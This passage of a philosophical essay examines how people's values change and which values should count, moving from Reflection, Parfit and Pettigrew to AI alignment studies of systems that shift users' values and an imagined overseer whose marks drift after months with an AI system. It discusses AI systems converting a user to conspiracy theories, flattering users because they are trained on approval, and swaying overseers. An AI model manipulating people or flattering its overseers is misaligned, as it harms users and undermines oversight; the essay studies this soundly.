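Most philosophers nevertheless find Reflection implausible, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, partly because people can foresee that misleading evidence will shape their later beliefs. Briggs (2009) collects counterexamples in *Distorted Reflection*. In one, from David Christensen, you are about to take LSQ, an imaginary drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection implies that you should already be 99% sure you can fly. But taking the drug is no evidence that you can fly, so you should remain as doubtful as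 you were.

In another example, adapted from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You think there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing, but he is so persuasive that you will end up certain he is right. If this happened 200 times, Persi would say "heads" about 100 times. He would know the answer in about 90 of those cases and guess in the other 10, getting about half of his guesses right, so the coin would have landed heads in about 95. Given that you will later be certain of heads, you should now think heads 95% likely, whereas Reflection requires 100%.

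Briggs's corrected principle subtracts the error you expect:

P(A | my later probability for A is r) = r − D

D is the amount by which you expect your later confidence to exceed what your evidence will then support.

| What will change your mind | Your later probability | What you should think now, given that | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable weather data | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Persi's report | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
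| LSQ | 99% | Almost 0% | Almost 99 points |

Judging how an influence would change your mind is more useful than always trusting or always ignoring your later self, because many influences both inform and mislead. In an example from Briggs, all the professors at William James University think people may believe things by choice. You are agnostic, and you expect that studying there would make you 90% confident that God exists. If you think the university would ruin your standards of evidence, you should give your later confidence no weight. If you think it would make you notice evidence you have been missing, then, supposing you will become 90% confident, you should be 90% confident now. If you expect some of each, you should discount your later confidence without dismissing it.

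Van Fraassen knew of Christensen's example and defended Reflection anyway. If a drug took away your control over your beliefs, he would deny that what you then said expressed your opinion. If you kept control, he thinks you should commit yourself now to using it well. He imagines scientists who discover that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that they will have this deficiency for the next five years. They should say that, since they know about the danger, they will take care to change their minds only for good reasons, rather than predict that they will become materialists. He compares them with people who predict rain when their chilblains ache and who, when the condition gets worse, learn to wait for more pain before predicting it.

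This advice is sensible for anyone who can recognise an influence while it is acting on them, but it is less help to a man who has drunk two bottles of wine and is confident he can drive home. Van Fraassen discusses this kind of case and admits there is a continuum between reasonable changes of mind and pathological ones. His defence works only if people can tell where on that continuum their own change of mind falls.

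Reflection is mainly a principle about beliefs, which can be wrong about the world, but it is less clear what a value could be wrong about. Van Fraassen extends the principle to values with the example of a boy called Pierino. Today Pierino would give three marbles for one block, but he knows that in a year he will give three blocks for one marble. If he trades away three marbles now and buys them back next year for nine blocks, he will have agreed to both trades and lost eight blocks. This suggests that a person's present values should lie within the range of values he thinks he might later hold, although van Fraassen no longer relies on arguments about losing trades.

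Pierino seems to have planned badly, but he doesn't clearly value the wrong thing. If he expects to love marbles next year, he should keep the ones he has, but he needn't love them yet. Likewise, if the young Russian expects to enjoy being rich, he has learned about his future tastes, not about who should have the land. But if he expected to find good evidence that small plots leave peasants hungry, he would have reason to doubt his plan today, because it depends on a belief about what would help them.

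Reflection is most useful for correcting the factual beliefs behind a value. The later self may deserve deference about these beliefs, with allowance for any foreseeable error, but that doesn't settle the rest of the disagreement. Someone who thinks there are moral facts could defer to the later self about those too, but they would need some reason to think that experience had brought it closer to the moral facts rather than merely changed its views.

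### Regretting having given way

When people distrust a change of mind, they often put it down to temptation. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that temptation tends to change people's judgment along with their desires. Suppose a woman has resolved to run before work. When the alarm rings, she may think that she slept badly, that it looks like rain and that it would be better on the whole to run tomorrow. Holton calls this a *judgment shift*. He defines a *resolution* as an intention someone forms in order to hold out against inclinations they expect to have. Weakness of will, in his view, is giving up a resolution too readily. The woman can therefore be weak-willed even though she does what she thinks best at the time.

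Holton thinks people keep resolutions largely by not reconsidering them. If someone who resolved to get up early lies in bed weighing the reasons again, temptation will already have affected how she weighs them. She should still respond to new facts, such as a fever. However, refusing to reconsider would protect a foolish resolution as well as a wise one, and she sometimes has to think a little to tell a good reason from an excuse.

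Michael Bratman, a philosopher who works on planning, looks at how the person will see the matter afterwards. If the woman would be glad she kept to her plan and would regret dropping it, she has a reason to keep to it even though she now prefers to stay in bed. If she stays in bed, by nine o'clock it no longer appeals to her and she wishes she had run. Bratman's condition favours her plan over her present preference, and not simply because the plan came first. It also fits P, who wishes after an episode of mania that his doctors had treated him sooner.

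Carter reasons in a similar way about an alcoholic who gives his partner the key to his wine cooler, asks her not to return it and later begs for it. She has good reason to think he will repudiate the craving once it has passed. But Carter adds that if the alcoholic would deeply repudiate his intention to stop drinking whenever he had a craving, the intention is not yet a settled part of his character. This concession is awkward because a strong craving often makes people resent their intention to stop.

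A person can also regret a change that was doing them good. Suppose the woman in the sect leaves for a month, begins to doubt its teachings, then goes back and bitterly regrets the month away. Her regret comes from the beliefs she had started to question, so it is poor evidence that her doubts were only a temptation.

Like Davis's argument, Bratman's condition can't help the Russian's wife, because her husband won't return to his old ideals and regret breaking his promise. The condition is most convincing for people like the runner, whose change of mind lasts only an hour. When the change is permanent, whether the person later regrets it shows only which values survived.

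### Being able to stop

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann applies these questions to artificial intelligence, arguing that human values are malleable, that some ways of changing them are acceptable and others aren't, and that AI systems have a growing power to affect how they change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, likewise concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system could prevent legitimate changes without persuading anyone, for example by catering so closely to a person's present tastes that they rarely encountered anything else.

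Ammann judges a change of values by how it came about, not by whether the new values are good. Three people in the sequence come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches a stream of jazz videos from a recommendation system and is obsessed within weeks.

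Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. The cult's methods left Elsa with little of this control. Finley's case is ambiguous. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company had commercial reasons for choosing those videos, and systems that choose videos this way can encourage compulsive use.

Ammann offers this account as a starting point, and it has a practical advantage over Christman's. An observer can often find out whether someone had time away from an influence, heard from people who disagreed with it and had a way to leave, without imagining what the person would think after ideal reflection. But people can undergo good changes that they can't stop. New parents can't pause parenthood once the baby has arrived, and few people think this makes their love for the child illegitimate.

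The ability to stop may also offer little protection if the influence weakens the wish to stop. Finley could have switched off the videos on any evening, but may have wanted them more each time. Daniel's enthusiasm also grew as he listened, so the fact that neither stopped doesn't show which of them was in control.

### Who applies the test?

The earlier and later selves may disagree about the result of any of these tests, so it matters who applies them. The young Russian thinks comfort has corrupted the man he will become, while the landowner thinks his younger self knew nothing about farms. The young man could rule out any change he dislikes by deciding that its cause corrupts people, and the landowner would probably approve of the experiences that gave him his present views.

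Briggs's discount is circular in the same way, because a person has to estimate D by their present standards. An applicant with poor standards of evidence might expect William James University to ruin those standards, and so discount an education that would have improved them. A third party, such as the Russian's wife, has her own values, and may be more willing to count her husband's change of mind as learning when it moves him towards her view than when it moves him away.

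Some questions have answers that can be checked regardless of what a person believes. A forecaster, for example, can compare his forecasts with the weather, whatever he thought of his methods beforehand. If a later self has become worse at questions with known answers, such as what happened last month or whether a document is genuine, its other judgments deserve more caution. This doesn't prove that its values have gone wrong, since a forgetful person may still be right about what matters.

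The two selves may also agree about methods even when they disagree about conclusions. The landowner would probably admit that weeks without sleep are a bad way to form a view about land, and the young socialist would probably admit that visiting farms is a good one. The young socialist could write down which methods he trusts before he changes, and the older man could compare that list with what happened to him. This would not help the woman who believes that her sleepless weeks saved her. She and her earlier self disagree about the method too, so anyone who has to choose between them must rely on standards that one of them rejects.

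## What happens when a rule favours the earlier values, the later values or both?

It is hard to judge how a person's values came to change, so a rule that didn't depend on such judgments would be convenient. It might always follow the earlier values, always follow the later ones, or give some weight to both. Philosophers have discussed such rules for people making their own choices. Computer scientists have since examined them for AI systems, which can also alter the values they are supposed to serve.

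### Do past desires give anyone a reason?

From the age of 7 until he was 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He then lost the desire, though he hadn't come to think poetry less worthwhile. Parfit asked whether his earlier desire still gave him a reason to write poems, and thought most people would find it hard to believe that it did.

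Many desires can be ignored once they lapse because they were conditional on lasting. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. Parfit's desire to be a poet didn't have this condition, so he couldn't dismiss it just because it had lapsed. He also imagined paying into a fund to save Venice for fifty years and then losing interest in the city. If his desires counted equally regardless of when he had them, and longer-lasting ones counted for more, he might have to keep paying for the rest of his life to satisfy a desire he no longer had.

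Parfit pointed out a difficulty with giving past desires no weight. Most people think it irrational to ignore what they will want in old age, but if a desire can lose its force merely because it is past, it is unclear why one that hasn't begun yet should have any. One reply is that a future self, unlike a past one, can be disappointed. But this makes the importance of fulfilling a desire depend on how people feel, and Dworkin's sailor cared about his boat, not about feeling pleased with it. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper also doubts Parfit's case for thinking that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about.

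Parfit treated changes of judgment differently. If someone stops wanting a thing because he now thinks it worthless, he can rationally ignore the old desire, unless he regards the change as a corruption, as the young nobleman did in advance. And if he can predict that he will come to a wiser opinion, he has in effect already adopted it, much as van Fraassen's Reflection implies. People must therefore give special weight to what they now believe is worth wanting. This is reasonable advice for someone making his own choice, but it doesn't settle what a doctor or an AI system should do for a person who is changing.

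### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. Whichever self is deciding should rate each option by a weighted average of how much they all value it:

value of an option = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is how much self 1 values the option and w₁ is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

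One of Pettigrew's examples is Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band and explore the emotional side of life through music. Her values recently changed, and she now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Suppose the earlier Blandine would rate the band at 10 and physics at 2, the present Blandine rates them at 4 and 7, and her future selves will agree with her present one. If the earlier Blandine has weight w, the band is worth 10w + 4(1 − w) and physics is worth 2w + 7(1 − w).

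| Weight on the earlier Blandine | Band | Physics | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | Physics |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 | Physics |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 5 | Band |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | Band |

The choice changes when w passes 3/11, or about 27%. If the earlier Blandine had used bigger numbers, rating the options 20 and 4, it would change at about 16%. The calculation assumes that a 10 means the same to both selves. Some philosophers deny that such comparisons are possible, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to the problem.

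Pettigrew defends giving the earlier self some weight by comparing Blandine with Roshni, who is leaning slightly against going to university. Her late grandmother wanted her to go, and had put her own interests aside to educate Roshni. Few people would think Roshni unreasonable if this tipped her decision. Blandine's younger selves also gave things up, practising and studying when they would have liked to be with their friends, and she owes her university place to them. Pettigrew concludes that she may give their values some weight, and that people in her position sometimes have to.

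For Pettigrew, the obligation arises only if the younger selves made a real sacrifice, meaning that they weren't trying to get something back. Young Blandine's hard work creates no duty to join the band if she practised to become a musician, because that was an investment. It may create one if she practised to give her later self a free choice. This condition prevents people from using sacrifices to gain control over their later selves. But it also means that an earlier self gains this kind of claim mainly by not trying to make one, so the obligation would do little for someone who gave things up to secure a particular future.

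Pettigrew thinks rationality sets few limits on how much weight a person gives each of their selves, though he suggests giving more to selves who share more of the person's memories, opinions and values. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he objects to the idea that people should choose the plan they now like best and then follow it to the letter. Under that rule, anyone with a plan for their whole life could never act on a new preference, and he doesn't see why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

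### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An AI system makes the problem harder because it may change the person whose values it is trying to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this formally. It represents a person's values as a *reward function*, which gives a score to each action the system might take. The score depends on the person's state of mind, which can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each action the system takes can change both the situation and the person's state of mind, so the person may later score the same action differently.

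In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he returns to his original outlook. The original Bob scores being shown the theories at −100, even when he imagines having become a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob scores it at +100. The scores for doing nothing come from another example with the same mathematical structure. The original Bob gives it 10 and the converted Bob gives it −100. The table shows the total scores over three steps, starting with the original Bob.

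| Values that score the steps | Do nothing each time | Show the theories each time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's converted values | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| The values he holds at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

The system should leave Bob alone according to his original values, but show him conspiracy theories every time according to his converted values. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every set of values the person might come to hold, as is true here.

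Scoring each step by the values held at that step favours converting Bob, though it seems like a fair compromise because each self judges only the time it lives through. Bob objects once, which lowers the score by 100, and approves from then on. Over ten steps, converting him would score 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of values and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by causing the change. They think this resembles what happens when developers train a recommender system to maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects the user's outlook at that moment.

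Someone might answer that if the figures are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, and that if the original Bob minded so much, he should have given a score worse than −100. But the converted Bob could then raise his own score to compensate, and the two could go on like this forever. The totals are meaningful only if both selves use the same scale, which Pettigrew's average also assumes.

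### Scoring everything by the starting values

A system could instead ignore every change in Bob's values. Under the *initial-reward* rule, it aims for the highest expected total by the values he held at the start:

U = Σ R₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), adding up t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

R₀ is the person's reward function at the start, sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the system's action at that step, and H is the number of steps. The formula doesn't include later reward functions, so changes in the person's values can't alter how the system scores an outcome.

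This rule comes closest of any in the model to giving earlier values binding authority. It is much stricter than an English advance refusal, because it covers everything the system does and the person can never withdraw it. Carroll and colleagues think developers could end up with a similar rule if they learned a user's preferences once and then trained a chatbot to satisfy them over long conversations.

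The rule protects Bob if he still has his original outlook when he starts using the system. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him the theories, and if he later recovers and wants it to stop, the best policy under the rule is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, a small-scale version of the lock-in that other writers fear for whole societies. Measuring Bob's values again every month might not help, because he would ask for more of the same each time.

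A system can also lock in someone's values by stopping them from trying anything new. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who likes delivering soup and has no interest in handling onions. Players come to enjoy whatever they do, so putting a single onion in a pot would shift half of this player's preference to onions. They would then deliver less soup, which is a loss by their starting values. Judged by those values, the robot does best by blocking their way to the onions, even when using one would improve the team's score.

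A rule that satisfies someone's earlier values can also destroy them. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's story into one about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will be averse to being one. An assistant that follows his starting values should still push him to become a poet, even though this would end the ambition that justified the push.

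Once Derek is a poet, he scores his life at −10 at every step. The initial-reward rule doesn't count those scores, so the best policy is to keep encouraging him for as long as the assistant runs. The policy would be the same if he scored his life at −10,000. A doctor who agreed with Dresser could weigh a patient's present suffering against an earlier request for treatment, but a system that follows the initial-reward rule can't give Derek's unhappiness any weight unless his starting values did.

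### Values the person would have developed anyway

Carroll and colleagues also consider scoring each step by the values the person would have held by then if the system had done nothing. If those values are uncertain, the rule weights each possibility by its probability. People's values develop whether or not they use an AI system, and this rule allows for that development instead of always using the values they held when measured.

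Suppose again that the system first meets Bob as a conspiracy theorist. Left alone, he would return to his original outlook after one step. Under the initial-reward rule, the system would show him the theories at all three steps, for a total reward of 300. The alternative rule scores the first step by his converted values and the other two by his original ones, so the best policy is to show him the theories once, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. This delays his recovery by a step but doesn't prevent it.

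The rule doesn't help Derek, however. Without the assistant he would have gone on dreaming of being a poet, so that ambition is still the standard and the assistant still pushes him into a life he dislikes. The rule also gives authority to whatever values a person would have developed anyway. If Bob's friends were about to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, the system would have to judge its later actions by the values they would have given him, and it would get no credit for helping him to think more carefully. Somebody also has to work out what he would have valued if he had never used the system.

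### Eight rules and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules altogether.

| Rule | Values that score each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step | The system converts Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | The system profits from any change that wins approval |
| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | Lock-in, or a life like Derek's |
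| Natural shifts | Those the person would have held by then without the system | Derek still becomes a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | In most of the examples, the system can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, ignoring all later steps | The system overlooks the damage it does later |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and Derek's problem can recur |
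| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold | The system may be able to do nothing |

Scoring by final values is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight, but it also rewards a system for changing the values of the person who will judge it. Under this rule, converting Bob is best even if there is only one step, since he will approve of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this rule, which could help explain why chatbots flatter their users. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry about judging a nudge by whether people approve of it afterwards, since they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew has looked for a better test for nudges.

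Making a system short-sighted doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If it looks only one step ahead, it can't learn to run a long campaign of persuasion, but it may choose clickbait, which gets immediate clicks and later makes users distrust its recommendations. A system that planned further ahead could account for that loss of trust, but it would also have more time to benefit from converting Bob.

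Under Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, *ParetoUD*, the system may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one to which no alternative is better by some of those values without being worse by others. A tutor could pass this test if the pupil would welcome the lessons both before and after learning from them.

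This rule leaves Bob alone, but its definition of harm is odd. The converted Bob would score doing nothing at −300, yet this doesn't count as harm because doing nothing is the baseline. The rule also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. If a system could turn a patient against medicine, the patient she might become could veto its reminders to take her tablets.

### How much the failures prove

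Carroll and colleagues show that each of the eight rules gives an undesirable or overcautious answer in at least one example. One such example is enough to show that a rule doesn't work everywhere, but not how often it would fail with real users. These eight failures also don't prove that every possible rule fails. Pettigrew's weighted average, for instance, isn't one of the eight rules. Whether an answer is undesirable is also a moral judgment, and Carroll and colleagues accept that readers may disagree with theirs.

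They also make a more general argument, using the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she has more energy, she wants to be nudged even on days when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. Because her scores are identical to Bob's, no rule based only on the scores and how they change can give both answers.

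Pettigrew's average has the same problem if the weights are the same for everyone. Suppose Bob has one self for each of the three steps, and each self rates the whole outcome by adding up its own scores. If the system converts him, his first self rates the outcome −300 and the other two each rate it 300. If it leaves him alone, all three rate the outcome 30. The average favours leaving him alone only if his first self has more than 45% of the weight, and at that weight it also favours leaving Diana on the couch. Pettigrew lets the weights vary, so he could give Bob's first self more than Diana's. But he would need a reason beyond the scores, such as that the conspiracy theories mislead Bob while exercise doesn't mislead Diana.

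The argument therefore counts against rules based on scores alone, but not against rules that also consider how a change came about. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people may have preferences about how others influence them, and that their model can express these only indirectly. Adding such information could allow a rule to distinguish Bob from Diana, but somebody would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, which a simple rule was meant to avoid. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose values are changing, even without a theory of what would be best for them.

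### Assistants that lag behind

Lock-in may not require a rule that deliberately favours earlier values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They build on a proposal by Kanwal and Tran (2026) for keeping one person's preferences coherent as they change, and extend it to groups. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values and updates it a little at a time:

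new model = (1 − λ) × old model + λ × the user's current values

The user's values also move partway towards the assistant's model at each step, because people rely on their assistants and find them convincing. Suppose a user's position on some question has long been 0, and experience moves it to 1. If λ is 0.1, the assistant's model moves only to 0.1, and its influence draws the user back towards 0.1. An assistant that learns slowly therefore holds back changes in the user's values, even though it is meant to track them.

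In the simulation, assistants, other people and experience all affect users' values, while the values that suit their society drift or suddenly shift. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a strong, unvarying pull from assistants can stop people from adapting in time, and they favour assistants that adjust more readily. Users may not notice the problem, because how much they use an assistant depends on how closely its values match theirs, and the two can match very well while both fall behind the changes in society.

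The simulation describes a way that lock-in could happen but doesn't show whether it has happened. Experiments do suggest that AI can shift people's views. The simulation also assumes that at any time some set of values suits a society best, so clinging to old values counts as a loss by definition. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting one's society may sometimes be a moral necessity. A woman who kept opposing a cruel custom after everyone around her had accepted it would do badly in their simulation, even if she was right.

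## Should an overseer's unexposed judgments override their later ones?

An overseer who changes their mind after eight months with an AI system may have learned something or been influenced by the system, but people's answers also vary from day to day. Nobody seems to have followed professional overseers for that long. The closest evidence comes from researchers who asked members of the public, and some scientists, to make the same kind of judgment more than once.

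### How often people change their answers anyway

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, such as how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices and showed six pairs of patients twice, with their details reordered so that people would not recognise them. The 404 participants in the analysis completed three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and hard choices were less stable than easy ones.

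No AI adviser took part in these sessions, so an overseer who reversed one judgment in ten might be no less consistent than anyone else who answers hard questions twice.

About half of the participants belonged to groups that relied on fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired and stopped reading the rest. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but people's choices look the same in both. The researchers ask whether AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two or none of these, and conclude that researchers need to know people's reasons.

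Experts' judgments are not always steadier. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas were AI-generated, but each researcher rated one idea from a published paper in both rounds. Their two scores for that idea agreed only moderately (intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). A researcher's score would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed.

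The study is better evidence of noise than of the drift mentioned in its title. The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, and there was no clear change in how much weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the AI system to the first round of scores, and the ideas it selected for the second round scored 0.29 points higher. But the repeated idea gained more than that without being changed, so the higher scores may not mean that the system selected better ideas.

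### What a conversation with AI can add

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether talking to an AI system changes what people value. They asked 200 American adults to write advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes where they live now. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. The models had instructions to help people think but not to recommend anything.

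People who had talked to a model then put more weight on their personal interests, especially success and status, relative to social concerns such as security, tradition and the welfare of others. Compared with the readers, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 of a standard deviation. The difference had disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. People's ratings of the model did not predict how far they shifted.

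The conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may have come from thinking for longer. The shift also disappeared quickly, but an overseer may record a verdict straight after dealing with the system, when such an influence would be strongest.

A chatbot instructed to persuade people can have a lasting effect on their moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how wrong certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was high and for strictness if it was low. Ratings that started low rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and were at 4.7 about two weeks later. Ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to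 6.8. Ratings changed little for acts paired with a neutral chatbot that talked about other things.

Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the neutral condition could hide this by averaging high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report further checks that ruled out this explanation. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the ratings did not change significantly after the conversation ended. People found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that many did not notice its influence. An overseer's confidence that nothing has swayed them is therefore weak evidence that their judgment is unaffected.

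Longer experiments have followed ordinary users. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a study, conducted with OpenAI, of people who talked to an AI every day for a month. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study that assigned 1,400 American adults to either 12 sessions with a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or no AI at all. Both studies examined whether people came to prefer an AI to other people for support or advice, but not how well they could judge an AI's work.

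Long use can also affect how carefully people check an AI's work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described checking less after repeated successes. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, saying this "snapped me out of it". An overseer whose values haven't changed could therefore start approving more answers because they read them less closely.

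### Reading a change of mind

Nadia, an imaginary overseer, checks answers from an AI system that advises people in debt. Before she starts, she marks 200 sample answers and rejects 60 of them. Eight months later she marks the same answers again, mixed in with new ones. She now accepts 36 of the answers she had rejected and rejects 6 she had accepted.

She has changed 42 marks, or 21%, which is close to the rate for the hardest kidney choices, where no AI was involved, so the total is not very informative. The direction of the changes is more informative. Thirty-six marks moved one way and six the other, which is much too lopsided to be only noise. If it were noise, the two sittings would be interchangeable, and about as many marks would have moved each way.

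Perhaps anyone would become more lenient after marking thousands of answers, whoever wrote them. The repeated idea in the Duke study suggests a way to check. The company could ask another group to mark the 200 answers before and after spending the same eight months reviewing letters from human debt advisers. Suppose this group's rejections fell from 60 to 50 on average, while rejections by overseers like Nadia fell from 60 to 30. If the groups were otherwise alike, working with the system would account for about 20 of the 30 fewer rejections among the overseers.

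To separate learning from influence, the company would also need Nadia's reasons. Twelve of the 36 answers press users to act by a certain date. She first took this for a sales trick, but has since read about people who lost their homes because they missed a court deadline. The other 24 tell users they are doing well and needn't bother a human adviser. She can't point to anything she has learned about these, and says only that they no longer bother her. The 6 answers she now rejects cite nonexistent repayment rules, which she has learned to recognise.

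Her change of mind about deadlines looks like learning, and the one about flattery looks like influence or habit. Real cases will rarely be this clear, because people can have good judgment they can't explain and can also pick up convincing explanations for bad judgment from a persuasive system.

### Why her later marks might count for more

If this were a question about Nadia's autonomy, her later marks would override her first ones, since Dworkin held that a capable person may cancel an earlier decision, even out of weakness. Her later marks would stand even if we could prove that the flattery had charmed her. Unlike P, she has no illness to recover from, and nobody would want her to forget what she knows about court deadlines.

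She can also remember why the deadline answers annoyed her and compare that view with her present one, which Mrs Black perhaps could not do. When she gave her first marks, she had never seen what happens to people who miss a hearing. That ignorance is much easier to demonstrate than a healthy person's ignorance of dementia.

Experience can make overseers more perceptive as well as more lenient. Nadia caught the invented rules because she had spent months reading answers, and a company that treated all exposure as contamination would lose that knowledge. Making her first marks permanent would preserve her early mistakes along with her good sense, much as the initial-reward rule would.

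It may also be hard to find overseers who are unexposed. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. Most new overseers will already have used some AI system, so at best their first judgments will predate their work with the one they oversee.

### When the influence comes from the thing she is judging

However, a decision can be challenged even if the person who made it had capacity. Suppose an elderly man with a clear mind gives his house to the solicitor who looks after his affairs. English law presumes undue influence in a case like this, so the solicitor has to show that the man decided freely, usually with evidence that he had independent advice. The man may insist that he meant to give the house away, but the court will still examine how he came to that decision.

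Nadia's change of mind deserves some of the same suspicion. If developers train the system on overseers' approval, it may learn to flatter her even though nobody intends it to.

Yet when a court sets the gift aside for undue influence, the man can make it again once he has had proper advice, so his earlier wishes don't bind him. By analogy, the company could ask Nadia to justify her new marks to somebody independent, but it would have no reason to hold her to the old ones for ever.

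Recusal rules have a similar result. An English judge must step aside if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. Nobody has to prove that anything swayed the judge, which is useful when an influence is hard to notice. But the case then goes to another judge, and nobody tries to find out what the first judge thought before meeting the parties.

Recusal is an imperfect comparison, because a judge who has heard months of evidence is better placed to decide than one who has heard none. People become suspicious when a judge has a private dinner with one of the parties, not when the judge hears evidence. Nadia can't separate the evidence from the influence, since both come from the system's answers. Some separation may still be possible, because in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who only read AI-written text shifted less than those who had a conversation.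 Overseers who read transcripts without chatting to the system might learn most of what they need with less influence on their values, but that would have to be tested on overseers.

### Deciding for other people

Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness was deciding about his own medical treatment, whereas Nadia decides what strangers in debt will read. Her right to shape her own life gives her no authority over theirs, either when she starts the job or eight months later. So neither autonomy nor precedent autonomy gives the company a reason to favor her later marks or her first ones. The company should ask which marks are more reliable and what she has a mandate to decide.

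After twenty years, a driving examiner might come to believe that rolling slowly through a stop sign is harmless. He may be right, and he can try to get the rule changed, but he shouldn't start passing candidates who do it. Likewise, if the company has promised users that its system will encourage them to see a human adviser, Nadia has no authority to drop that standard just because she no longer notices when an answer breaks it. But the promise doesn't give her first impressions special status. If her early marks were stricter than the published standard, she was exceeding her authority then too.

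How sure the company needs to be depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is good, *B* the benefit lost by blocking a good answer, and *H* the harm done by allowing a bad one. Allowing the answer is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means:

p > H / (H + B)

If allowing a bad answer is as bad as blocking a good one, the company should allow any answer that is probably good. If allowing a bad answer is nine times worse, it should allow only answers that it is more than 90% sure are good. Suppose Nadia's change of mind raises the probability that an answer is good from 30% to 70%. That would be enough to allow it in the first case but not in the second, even though her later view is probably right in both.

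### What alignment writers think about corrupted reflection

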